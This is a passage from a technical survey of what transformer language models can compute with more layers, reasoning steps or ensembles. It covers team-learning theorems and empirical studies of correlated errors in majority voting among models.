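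If each of the *H* heads outputs *d* numbers with a precision of *p* bits, the professions contribute at most *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits to that summary. The extra 1 accounts for a number that each head uses to compute an average. A complete list of the professions takes *n* log₂ *n* bits if each can be any of *n* possibilities. Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer must make errors whenever *H*(*d* + 1)*p* is less than *n* log₂ *n*. If the shortfall is *R* bits, the probability of a wrong answer on randomly chosen lists and questions is at least *R*/(3*n* log₂ *n*).

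A layer with 32 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number has a capacity of 66,048 bits. A list for 4,096 people takes 49,152 bits, so the theorem does not apply. A list for 8,192 people takes 106,496 bits, which exceeds the capacity by 40,448 bits, so the layer must get at least 12.7% of the questions wrong. Doubling the number of heads raises the capacity to 132,096 bits, and the theorem no longer requires any errors for lists of this length, although a long enough list would bring the limit back.

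An extra layer helps much more, because the model can find Helen in one layer and her profession in the next. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their result no longer holds with more than one layer. They suspect that larger models have a similar weakness, and offer what they call anecdotal evidence that models fail on much shorter lists. But modern language models have dozens of layers, so the theorem cannot explain the error about Chopin's father.

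Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extend the result to any fixed number of layers without relying on an unproven conjecture. They construct a task that combines *L* functions in sequence. A model with *L* + 1 layers can solve it with very few parameters, while a model with *L* layers fails if the product *Hdp* is no greater than *n* raised to the power 2⁻⁴ᴸ, where *n* is now the length of the prompt. This is strong evidence in principle that extra width cannot efficiently replace depth. However, the bound is numerically very weak. For a two-layer model of the size in the example above, it guarantees failure only for prompts of at least 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ tokens, or about 10¹²³³.

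### What more layers make possible

Computer scientists describe the limits of deeper models using circuits, which are networks of simple gates. Here, each gate computes "and", "or", "not" or a majority vote of its inputs. A circuit's depth is the largest number of gates a signal passes through between input and output. A problem is in the class TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for every input length, with the number of gates growing at most polynomially with that length. These circuits can do many computations in parallel, but only a fixed number in sequence.

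Kolaitis and Sengupta survey the proofs that a transformer with a fixed number of layers, answering without intermediate work, can solve only problems in TC⁰. The proofs replace each layer with a small circuit and stack the circuits. Longer inputs make the stack wider but not deeper. The results assume that numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input length. A transformer may perform trillions of operations in a pass, but it cannot make each one depend on the one before, so counting operations is misleading.

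Many easy problems appear to lie outside TC⁰, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network, or tracking the order of five cups through a long series of swaps. Nobody has proved that these problems lie outside it, and Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that nobody has even ruled out that TC⁰ contains every polynomial-time problem. Peng and colleagues use a related limit, on memory, to argue that multi-layer transformers cannot reliably solve certain logic problems, also assuming unproven conjectures. They call such results "mere warnings" because the results apply only above some unknown input size.

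Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) find in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* that a model can solve both problems if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length. In the cups example, following 1,024 swaps one at a time would take 1,024 steps. The model could instead combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, all at the same time, then combine the pairs into fours, and so on. After ten rounds, a single rearrangement is left, which gives the final order.

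They calculate that 32 layers, the depth of some smaller open models, are enough to track a state through 107 symbols and to determine whether points are connected in networks of up to 128 points. With 80 layers, as in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the limits rise to 440,000 symbols and 2.1 billion points. By these figures, every four extra layers double the length of string a model can handle, and every two double the size of the network. If the usual conjectures are true, a model with a fixed number of layers could match this only if its width grew faster than any polynomial.

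The figures describe what a transformer of this depth could do with suitable parameters, which training may not find. In Merrill and Sabharwal's state-tracking experiments, though, the depth that small models needed to learn the task closely matched the theory. In the running-time argument, going from 32 to 80 layers only multiplies the running time by 2.5, but for these tasks it makes the difference between failing on a page of text and succeeding on a long book. Neither task needs exponential time, so the result does not contradict Xu and colleagues.

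### Reasoning steps as additional computation

A model can also take more sequential steps without extra layers by writing intermediate tokens before its answer. Each token takes a full pass through the model and becomes part of the input to the next pass, so writing a thousand tokens takes a thousand sequential passes.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can simulate *t* steps of a Turing machine in *t* reasoning steps. A Turing machine is a simple theoretical computer that moves along a tape and reads and writes one symbol at a time. Each new token records one of the machine's steps, including which symbol it wrote and which way it moved, so the tokens serve as the machine's memory. To find the symbol at the machine's current position, the model adds up all the moves so far, searches for the last step at which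 the machine was in the same place, and reads what it wrote there. The proof uses a simplified form of attention and a slight change to one standard component.

Kolaitis and Sengupta, and Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), show that the number of reasoning steps determines what a fixed transformer can solve.

| Reasoning steps for an input of length *n* | What a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve |
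|---|---|
| none | only problems in TC⁰ |
| on the order of log *n* | still only problems in TC⁰ |
| on the order of *n* | all tasks of tracking a state with finitely many values, but nothing that needs much more than *n*² time |
| polynomial in *n* | exactly the polynomial-time problems |
| no limit | everything that a program can compute |

The last row matters for the argument from running time. The polynomial limit applied to the whole answer only because the model wrote at most a polynomial number of tokens. Without that cap on tokens, reasoning steps can take a model beyond polynomial time, which extra layers cannot do, and it can then solve exponential-time tasks if it writes for long enough. Theorem 3 still applies to any such model that always stops, as Xu and colleagues explicitly conclude for models that reason before they answer. There is still some truth on which the model errs,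 but an exponential-time task need no longer be an example.

Sikka and Sikka doubt that reasoning models overcome the limits they describe, though they present this as an intuition and leave a full analysis to later work. One reason they give is that each reasoning step is still the same limited operation, and a step may itself require a harder computation. This objection fails for any task that can be divided into easy steps, as the simulation of a Turing machine shows. A Turing machine can do almost nothing in one step, yet with enough steps it can run any program. The limit is the number of steps, because a hard computation can consist entirely of easy ones.

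Their other, much better reason is that models can write far fewer reasoning tokens than many complex tasks would need. If a model used one token for each step of Held–Karp, the 20-city problem would take about 400 million tokens, while Sikka and Sikka give a window of about a million for Gemini and GPT-4.1. Merrill and Sabharwal also consider a polynomial number of passes through a large model "likely intractable in practice". But this is a resource limit that developers can and do raise, and models already have enough tokens for a task with a few thousand easy steps.

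Reasoning steps can replace layers, but how many are needed depends on the task. Chen and colleagues show that a single layer with *L* reasoning steps solves the task for which a model without such steps needs more than *L* layers or a very large width. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a similar result by Li and colleagues, in which reasoning steps let a model with a constant number of layers solve problems that would otherwise need proportionally many. Adding layers is more efficient for state tracking, where a logarithmic number of layers is enough but a logarithmic number of reasoning steps is not. Peng and colleagues prove that a single layer needs on the order of √(*n*/*Hdp*) reasoning steps to apply a function repeatedly, so the number of steps may have to grow with the prompt. With the constants in their proof and the layer from the example above, however, this bound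 reaches one step only when *n* exceeds 650 million.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reasoning text helps models in the way the theory predicts. The paper proves that a model whose reasoning is replaced with filler, or with a restatement of the question, can do no better than a circuit of fixed depth, however it was trained. The researchers then trained small transformers to multiply long sequences of elements from a finite group, a task much like following the cups. With written reasoning, the models solved every length tested, from 8 to 128. When the researchers erased the reasoning, accuracy fell to chance. Models trained without reasoning did well on short sequences, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Models with more layers handled longer sequences before this happened.

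He and colleagues also erased the reasoning of open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, while shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing everything. These results show that the models depend on what they write, but they are weaker evidence of why. Erasing a finished chain of reasoning usually erases the answer too, and nobody knows how well the best circuit of fixed depth would do on these problems. The group task is better evidence of why, because the theory makes a definite prediction for each length.

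### What failures on small tasks show

Xu and colleagues think their string-listing experiment with models from 2023 and 2024 confirms the running-time argument. Llama 2 first failed at length three, Llama 3 at four, GPT-3.5 at six and both versions of GPT-4 at seven. Xu and colleagues conclude that the number of parameters made no significant difference, but the two Llama models had the same number of parameters and different results, so the test does not isolate the effect of size.

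A failure at length seven, or even ten, does not support the theorem, because success there would not have counted against it. With one token per letter, the answer would fill a million-token window at about length sixteen, where it has 65,536 strings and more than a million letters. Below that length, the task is to write down a simple sequence in which each string follows from the one before by a rule much like adding one to a number.

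The results for a three-letter alphabet make the running-time explanation even less likely. GPT-4 Turbo listed all 243 strings of length five made from a, b and c. That list has 1,215 letters, more than the 896 in the list it failed to produce for length seven. It then failed when Xu and colleagues replaced the letters with x, y and z, which doesn't change the computation. Small slips are a more plausible cause. If a model has an independent 99% chance of writing each string correctly, it produces a complete list of 128 only 28% of the time. Voting at each step can reduce this problem.

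Sikka and Sikka support their view with a newer test, from a 2025 paper by researchers at Apple called *The Illusion of Thinking*. It reports that the performance of reasoning models collapses on harder versions of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for *n* disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so writing it out takes exponential time. But the cause of a collapse can depend on the number of disks. Twenty disks need 1,048,575 moves, and a model with a window of a million tokens would run out of space even if each move took only one token. Ten disks need just 1,023 moves, and a simple rule gives each one, so a failure there must have another cause. If the examiner accepts a program that prints the moves instead of a list of them, a few lines are enough for any number of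 disks.

Davidovich and Ringel tested more carefully what transformers learn, though without reasoning steps. They trained transformers on small versions of a task, then gave them a few examples of larger versions to see whether they had learned a method that works at any size. The models learned to sort, to find a short string in a longer one and to continue a repeated pattern. Even very deep models failed to find shortest paths, calculate the maximum flow through a network or parse sentences with a formal grammar. The parsing failure is consistent with a limit they also derive for extremely wide transformers, which under certain assumptions cannot learn tasks that need substantially more than quadratic time. That limit does not rule out learning to find shortest paths or calculate maximum flow, so it does not explain those two failures.

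## When an ensemble counts as one model

Developers can also combine several models instead of enlarging one. Xu and colleagues say such an ensemble is "essentially a single LLM". They leave out the proof, but it is short.

### The missing proof

Suppose an ensemble has three members, *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃, and a rule *c* that turns their answers into one. Its output on an input *s* is

*H*(*s*) = *c*(*s*, *h*₁(*s*), *h*₂(*s*), *h*₃(*s*)).

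A program can compute *H* by running the members one after another and then applying the rule. If the members and the rule always stop, so does the program, and *H* is a total computable function. This remains true after training on *i* samples, because the program can first train each member on those samples. Theorem 3 therefore applies to *H* as it does to any single model, and there is a computable truth on which the ensemble errs at every stage of training.

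The rule can be a vote or another model that reads all the answers and writes its own, and it can include a member that checks the others. Ensembles that merge partial outputs during generation don't fit the formula, but one program can still carry out the whole process.

Theorem 1 also applies to ensembles. If a program can list a set of models and a set of rules for combining their outputs, a program can also list every finite ensemble built from them. Theorem 1 then implies that all of these ensembles err on at least one common truth.

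The same reasoning applies to a time limit. If each of *k* members takes at most *n*³ steps, running them all takes at most *k*·*n*³ steps, and counting the votes adds little. As with extra layers, only the multiplier grows. Running the members in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the total number of steps.

A vote does not get around the limits on circuit depth either. For a yes-or-no question, a model with a fixed number of layers and no reasoning steps corresponds to a circuit of some fixed depth *d*. If the members' circuits sit side by side and feed one majority gate, the combined circuit has depth *d* + 1, however many members there are. The number of gates stays polynomial even with *n*² members for an input of length *n*. If following a long series of cup swaps lies outside TC⁰, as most computer scientists suspect, a vote among such models cannot follow series of every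 length.

If the members instead work in turn, each reading what the previous one wrote, ten models with 32 layers each perform 320 layers of computation in sequence. However, each model can pass on only what it writes.

Sikka and Sikka concede that several models together "can obviously achieve higher abilities" than any one of them alone. They cite Herbert Simon and Marvin Minsky, two pioneers of AI who thought that intelligence could emerge from parts that are not themselves intelligent. This is compatible with what Xu and colleagues claim, because a team can outdo all its members and still fail their test, which is to be right about every possible truth.

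The concession fits less well with Sikka and Sikka's own argument. By their count, ten models that each make one pass over the same prompt perform ten times *N*²·*d* operations. That lets them handle somewhat longer inputs than one model can. But if the number of operations a task needs grows faster than *N*²·*d*, any fixed number of models will fall short once the input is long enough.

### A right member and a right answer

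The table shows the answers of three models to four yes-or-no questions, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

| Question | Model A | Model B | Model C | Majority vote | Truth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

On the first three questions, each model makes one mistake and the vote makes none, so the ensemble does better there than any of its members. On question 4, the models answer 1, 1 and 0, so the vote is 1. The correct answer is 0, so the ensemble is wrong although model C is right.

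This team gets all four questions right if only one member has to be right, but only three if the ensemble itself has to answer correctly. A different voting rule would not help. The models give exactly the same answers to questions 3 and 4, but the correct answers differ, so any rule that uses only the members' answers must get at least one of the two wrong. A rule can do better only by examining the question itself, which means doing some of the work that the members were supposed to do.

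An ensemble can contain a right answer to every question and still choose the wrong one every time. Suppose one model always answers yes and another always answers no. For every yes-or-no question, one of them is right, even if the question is whether a program halts, so the only difficulty is choosing between them. If a computable rule makes the choice, we can define the correct answer to each question as the opposite of what the rule chooses, which makes the ensemble wrong on all of them.

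The diagonal argument applies to the selector even if its rule learns from earlier questions. The construction can run that rule on the correct answers so far to determine which model the rule will choose for the next question, then set the correct answer so that the other model is right.

If questions can have many possible answers, every member of the ensemble may be wrong, because a truth built as in Theorem 2 can differ from each member's answer. In that case, even a perfect judge could not find a right answer among them.

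### Teams of learning machines

Learning theorists have studied this difference between a team and a single machine for decades. *Probabilistic Inductive Inference*, by Ambainis, describes the standard setting. A learning machine reads the values *f*(0), *f*(1), *f*(2) and so on of an unknown function, and from time to time it proposes a program for the whole function. It learns *f* in the limit if it eventually settles on one program that computes *f*. In the least demanding version of team learning, a team learns *f* if at least one member does, even if nobody can tell which.

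By this standard, a team can learn more than any single machine can. This follows from the non-union theorem, which states that there are two families of functions such that one machine can learn the first and another can learn the second, but no machine can learn both. *Unions of identifiable classes of total recursive functions* credits J. Barzdin with a 1974 proof, and the textbook chapter *Team and Probabilistic Learning* credits Lenore Blum and Manuel Blum.

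The first family in the Blums' version contains the functions that are zero at all but finitely many inputs. A machine can learn these by always proposing the values seen so far and zero everywhere else. It revises this proposal only when another nonzero value turns up, which happens finitely often. The second family contains self-describing functions, whose first value, *f*(0), is the position of a program for *f* in a list of all programs. A machine can learn these by reading *f*(0) and proposing the program at that position.

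Now suppose a single machine *M* learns the whole first family. One can construct a self-describing function on which it fails:

1. Let *f*(0) be the number of the very program that carries out this construction. A program can refer to its own text, so this is allowed.
2. Consider two ways to continue, either with zeros only or with a single 1 followed by zeros. Both results belong to the first family, so *M* must learn both. They are different functions, so *M* cannot keep its present proposal in both cases.
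3. Try longer and longer stretches of both continuations until *M* changes its proposal on one of them. Adopt that stretch as the next values of *f*, and return to step 2.

The resulting function is computable and self-describing, but *M* never stops changing its proposal for it. So no machine that learns the first family also learns the second, although a team of two machines can learn both.

Smith's *The power of pluralism for automatic program synthesis* (1982) extended this to teams of every size. If a team succeeds whenever at least one member does, then for each number *n* there is a family of functions that some team of *n* + 1 machines can learn but no team of *n* machines can.

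Pitt (1989), in *Probabilistic inductive inference*, proved that teams of *n* machines, at least one of which must succeed, can learn the same families as single machines that make random choices and succeed with probability at least 1/*n*. A single machine can match a team by picking a member at random and imitating it, but the converse is much harder to prove. A team of ten may therefore learn something that no single machine can learn reliably, but someone who needs one answer and picks a member at random may fail nine times out of ten.

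If more than half of a team's members must learn each function, however, a single machine can learn everything the team does. Jain and Sharma report this result, due to Pitt and Carl Smith, in *On Aggregating Teams of Learning Machines*. If only half must learn each function, a single machine may not be able to match the team, as the team of two in the non-union theorem shows.

*Aggregating Inductive Expertise* (Osherson, Stob and Weinstein, 1986) gives a method for combining three machines, at least two of which are right, without looking at the data. The method compares two machines at a time and switches to another pair whenever either machine changes its program or their programs give different values for the same input. It eventually stays with one pair, because two successful machines would stop giving it reasons to switch. At least one machine in any pair is right, so the method runs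 both programs and takes whichever answer comes first. That answer is correct because the two programs never contradict each other.

*Unions of identifiable classes of total recursive functions* shows that if, for each pair of three families, some machine can learn both, then a single machine can learn all three. This also follows from the majority result. Each family is in two of the three pairs, so two of the three machines can learn every function in it, and a single machine can therefore replace all three.

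### When a program can find the right member

No computable rule can always settle on a successful member's program. If one could, the rule and the two members in the non-union theorem would together form a single machine that learns both families, which is impossible. Testing each member's program on known values and rejecting any that gets one wrong fails in the standard setting because a program may never stop. If a program has given no answer for the input 7 after a billion steps, a selector cannot know whether to wait longer or reject it. Ambainis calls this failure to answer an error of omission and identifies such errors as the main source of trouble in this area.

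This does not carry over to the setting of Xu and colleagues, because their models always stop. Suppose a selector keeps every version of every member, in the order *h*₁ untrained, *h*₂ untrained, *h*₁ after one sample, *h*₂ after one sample, and so on. It always uses the first version that agrees with all the samples so far, just as the learner for Theorem E3 does with its list of candidate functions. It can detect every disagreement, because each version always gives an answer. So if any member ever reaches a version that makes no errors, the selector also ends up with an error-free version.

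One model can therefore learn every truth that at least one member of a finite team can learn. This supports the phrase "essentially a single LLM" more strongly than the closure argument does, since it shows that a team in this setting has no extra learning power, even when only one member has to succeed. The result is consistent with the example of the two trivial models, because neither of them was right about every question. Like Theorem E3, it applies only in the long run.

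Whether an ensemble counts as one model also depends on having samples that can expose a mistake. Much of a language model's training text is writing by people, with no matching collection of sentences marked as wrong. Learning theorists model this by showing a machine only the members of a set of strings, called a language, and never telling it what lies outside the set. Osherson and colleagues prove that in this case no computable rule can combine every team of three machines, even if two of the three are always right and the rule can inspect their programs. Jain and Sharma put the cut-off for the share of machines that must be right at two thirds for languages, compared with half for functions.

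More computing power would not remove this obstacle. According to *On the non-existence of maximal inference degrees for language identification* (1993), there are two learnable families of languages whose union no machine can learn, even with an oracle (a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can). By contrast, a learner with no limits on computation could learn every computable function.

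A chatbot, however, only has to produce acceptable text, not identify a whole language. Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2025) study this easier task in *On Union-Closedness of Language Generation*. In their setting, a generator sees more and more valid strings and must eventually produce only new valid ones. They prove that two generators can each succeed on their own family of languages while no single generator succeeds on both.

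Two families of languages made up of whole numbers illustrate the idea. In the first family, each language contains all but finitely many of the positive numbers, and perhaps some negative ones. In the second, each contains all but finitely many of the negative numbers. A generator that counts upwards eventually stops making mistakes on any language in the first family, and one that counts downwards does the same on the second.

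An adversary can defeat any combination of the two. It shows positive numbers in order until the combined generator outputs a positive number that has not yet appeared. The combined generator must eventually do this, because all the remaining valid numbers might be positive. The adversary permanently leaves out that number, shows one more negative number, and repeats the process. The final language contains every negative number, so the second generator alone would have succeeded, but the combined generator has made infinitely many mistakes.

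Hanneke and colleagues do not require their generators to be computable. But if the combined generator in this example is a program, another program can carry out the adversary's steps and decide which numbers belong to the final language. The failure therefore does not depend on the final language being uncomputable. Hanneke and colleagues contrast this failure with classification, where the examples come with correct labels and the union of two learnable families is always learnable.

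### Growing ensembles, human judges and tools

The closure argument assumes a fixed number of members, but the number could grow with the input. For example, the task might be to decide whether some of *n* given numbers add up to a given total. An ensemble of 2ⁿ runs could check one selection of numbers in each run and answer yes if any run finds the total. A majority vote would not work, since only one run may find it. With 30 numbers, the ensemble needs about a billion runs. Such an ensemble no longer runs in polynomial time, so it can solve problems that its members may be unable to solve alone. But one program can still carry out all the runs, so Theorem 3 still applies.

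The theorem does not cover an infinite series of members that no program can produce. For example, the *n*-th member could store the correct answers to all halting questions of length *n*. Each member would be a finite table, but together they would answer every halting question. Nobody could build such a series, because no general method exists for filling in the tables.

A person who picks the best answer can also take an ensemble outside the theorem, whether or not human thought is computable. The diagonal proof first runs the ensemble on a question, then uses the output to define the correct answer. This fails if the person already knows the correct answer or can look it up, because the output then depends on that answer. Xu and colleagues accordingly count human control among the aids that can help a model past the limits they prove. If the person lacks such knowledge and picks the most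 convincing answer, and a program could imitate those choices, the person is just another combining rule and the theorem still applies. When every member is wrong, even a well-informed judge can only reject the answers or supply a new one.

Giving the members different tools raises a similar issue. Xu and colleagues apply their exemption for outside knowledge to search engines, code interpreters and calculators, on the grounds that these tools supply information about the truth that is not in the training samples. A database of court cases does supply such information for questions about court cases, but a calculator is a fixed program and has no information about an arbitrary truth. A team whose members use a calculator, a calendar program and a chess engine is still one computable function, so by the diagonal proof there is a truth on which it errs. A code interpreter can take a team beyond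 polynomial time if its programs may run long enough, but they need a time limit to guarantee that the team always answers, and with that limit the team is again a total computable function.

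## How much voting among models reduces errors

An ensemble is still one computable function, so it still errs on some input. But it may err much less often than its members. How much less depends mainly on how often the members get the same questions wrong.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions, each is wrong 20% of the time, and their errors are independent. All three are wrong with probability 0.2³ = 0.008, and exactly two are wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 = 0.096. The majority is therefore wrong 10.4% of the time, about half as often as a single model.

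If three models each get 20% of questions wrong and always err on the same ones, the majority is also wrong 20% of the time, so voting doesn't help. If no two models ever err on the same question, the majority is never wrong. The majority's error rate reaches its maximum of 30% when every error by one model coincides with an error by exactly one other, because each wrong majority then involves only two errors instead of three.

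Condorcet's jury theorem, published in 1785, generalises the independent case. As *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) states it, if each of *M* voters is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

*P* = Σ C(*M*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ᴹ⁻ᵏ,

where the sum runs over every *k* that makes a majority and C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of *M*. This probability approaches 1 as *M* grows, on two conditions. Each voter must be right more than half the time, and the voters must err independently. The table shows how often the majority is wrong when the errors are independent.

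| Voters | Each wrong 20% of the time | Each wrong 40% of the time | Each wrong 60% of the time |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 35.2% | 64.8% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 26.7% | 73.3% |
| 25 | 0.04% | 15.4% | 84.6% |

In the last column the first condition fails, and every extra voter makes the result worse.

The size of the lead also matters. According to *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026), if independent voters are each right with probability *p*, a majority that leads by *d* votes is right with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵈ). With 14 independent voters who are each right 70% of the time, the majority is right 93.8% of the time overall, but only 84.5% of the time after an 8–6 split. For a given *p*, the probability depends only on the lead and not on the total number of votes, so a vote of 501 to 499 is no more reliable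 than two voters who agree.

Voting often reduces errors much less than it would if the models' errors were independent. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* combined three classifiers of speakers at city council meetings, all built on the same language model but given different examples or context. They were right 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2% of the time. Their majority vote was right 87.7% of the time, compared with the 94.3% expected if their errors were independent.

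### When more votes make the answer worse

A model that is right most of the time overall can still be wrong most of the time on particular questions. In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) studied how this affects voting among repeated answers from one model. They had GPT-3.5 check 500 factual claims, choosing from four possible verdicts on each call, and took the most common verdict for each claim. As the number of calls rose from 2 to 1,000, accuracy first rose and then fell. On one claim, the model gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong verdict 56% of the time, so a large enough vote would almost certainly get that claim wrong.

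A mixture of easy and hard questions can produce such a rise and fall. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on each easy yes-or-no question and 40% of the time on each hard one, and that 60% of the questions are easy. One call is right 67.0% of the time, a vote of three 70.4% and a vote of five 71.1%. With 25 calls accuracy falls to about 66%, and with more calls it approaches 60%, the share of easy questions. Accuracy on the easy questions gets close to 100% within a few calls because 85% is far above one half, while accuracy on the hard ones falls slowly because 40% is only a little below it. Chen and colleagues derive a formula for the best number of calls, which gives 5.2 here.

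With more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority. If the model had divided its wrong verdicts equally among the three other options, each would have received 22%, and the right verdict would have won with 34%. Voting therefore works best when wrong answers are spread across different options. *Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) proves that, as more samples are added, the accuracy of a vote among them converges to a limit that depends only on how the model distributes its answers.

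The same limit appears in a vote among different models with correlated errors. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) gives each model a score on each question, partly common to all models and partly its own, and counts an answer as wrong when the score is too low. If a share *ρ* of the variation in scores is common, and each model is right with probability *α*, the error rate of an ever larger ensemble approaches

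Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − *α*)/√*ρ*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. For models that are each wrong 20% of the time, with *ρ* = 0.5, this is 11.7%. An unlimited number of such models would make more errors than three independent ones. The remaining errors are the questions on which each model is more likely to be wrong than right.

### How often models make the same mistakes

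*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly, using questions from two public leaderboards.

| Models | Questions | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 12.7% |
| 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Pairs of models from the same company agreed more often. So did pairs of accurate models, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for shared companies and, where known, shared architectures. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Mistakes in the answer key would also make accurate models appear to err together. But a wrong option that many models choose can win a vote regardless of why they choose it.

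Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy:

*κ* = (observed agreement − expected agreement)/(1 − expected agreement).

Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. The more accurate the models were, the more similar their mistakes were, beyond what chance would produce. This weakens the case for combining the best models, but higher accuracy still limits shared errors, since two models that are each wrong on 5% of questions can both be wrong on at most 5%.

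*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions whose outcomes were known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These figures probably overstate the shared mistakes, because the outcomes are partly unpredictable. For example, two forecasters who give every fair coin toss a 50% chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake.

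A more direct test of voting comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct label for each of the 1,000 items was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. Kohli converts this into a number of effective votes:

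9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18.

The share of correct votes therefore varies from item to item about as much as it would with 2.18 independent voters. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to fewer than 2.6 independent voters.

The panel of nine models was right on 72.0% of items, whereas a simulation with independent errors predicted about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, although independent errors would have produced fewer than one. When all nine gave the same label, it was wrong 9.1% of the time. Weighting the votes by accuracy, or using a standard method for estimating each voter's reliability, closed at most 11% of the gap between actual and predicted accuracy.

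The best single model scored 71.8%, almost the same as the panel. On two similar tests it beat the panel, by 84.2% to 77.7% and by 91.2% to 88.7%. However, someone without the correct labels may not know which model is best. The nine models averaged 67.5% on the first test, so the vote beat a randomly picked model by 4.5 percentage points on average. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of an ambiguous sentence.

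Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) report in *Consensus is Not Verification* that voting did not consistently improve factual accuracy. They drew 25 answers per question from each of five open models and also pooled all 125 answers. The yes-or-no questions covered general facts, common sense, expert knowledge and future events. On the general facts, one model's accuracy rose from 74.0% for an average single answer to 79.9% for its majority answer, while three of the others changed by no more than 0.1 percentage points. On the expert questions, single answers were right only 10% to 28% of the time, so the table's last column applies to most of the models.

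The tests had only 35 expert questions and 100 of each other kind, so a gain of a few points would be hard to detect. Yes-or-no questions also have only one possible wrong answer, so errors can't be split among several options. This makes the format the least favourable for voting when a model is wrong more often than right, although Denisov-Blanch and colleagues regard it as the most favourable. Their results do support the narrower conclusion that repeated sampling does little to correct a mistake the model usually makes. Raising the sampling randomness setting from 0.7 to 1.0 changed the most common answer in only 2.9% of cases.

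Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also looked for agreement where no correct answer exists. They showed models 10,000 random strings of characters and told them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs agreed more often than chance, with a chance-corrected agreement of up to 0.35. Shared knowledge of facts cannot explain this. A common preference for a particular letter cannot explain it either, because the measure already subtracts the agreement expected from how often each model picks each letter. The researchers attribute the remaining agreement to other biases the models share.

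### Finding the right answer among many samples

An ensemble can contain a right answer without giving it as the final answer. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured this difference by drawing up to 10,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 mathematics problems. They define coverage as the share of problems with at least one right answer.

| Samples per problem | At least one right answer | Best method of selection |
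|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 82.9% | 40.50% |
| 10,000 | 98.44% | 41.41% |

Brown and colleagues selected answers by majority vote, by scores from a separate model, and by a vote weighted by those scores. If a model finds the right answer 1% of the time, 100 independent samples have a 63% chance of containing it, and 10,000 almost certainly do. A majority vote still fails if a wrong answer is more common. Having a right answer somewhere among the samples also means little by itself. Brown and colleagues observe that any model that gives every possible text some chance would produce a right answer to every problem with unlimited samples. To check that the right answers were not lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind 105 correct answers to a set of simpler problems and found more than 90% of it valid.

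Choosing the right answer is much easier when a program can test the candidates. On a benchmark of real software bugs, another model fixed 15.9% with one attempt at each bug and 56% with 250 attempts, as judged by the software's own tests. However, the tests for about 11% of the problems gave inconsistent results for the same code.

Newer work has improved the selection of correct answers without an outside check. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) takes 12 answers from one strong model and selects among them by their agreement with other models. On one benchmark, this method reached 56.7% accuracy, compared with 36.7% for a vote among the model's own answers. On the other six benchmarks, the gains ranged from 0.5 to 7.2 points. So different models can supply information that more samples from one model do not, even though the models' errors are correlated. Agreement among models still cannot expose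 some of the errors they share.

### A million votes in a row

Voting helps much more on long tasks made of easy steps. The Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks takes more than a million moves, and one wrong move spoils the solution. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports that a system called MAKER completed the puzzle without a mistake by voting separately on each move.

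Suppose a model gets each move wrong 0.1% of the time, independently. Without voting, its chance of completing the whole puzzle correctly is less than one in 10⁴⁵⁵. If the system instead keeps asking the model until one of two candidate moves leads by three votes, the chance of a wrong decision on each move is about one in a billion, by the formula for a vote's lead. The chance of completing the puzzle correctly is then 99.9%.

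This calculation assumes that the right move is the most likely answer at every step. A single position in which the model usually chose the same wrong move would probably have made the run fail. In the experiment, a few moves took notably more rounds of voting than the rest, but the errors were independent enough that voting selected the right move every time.

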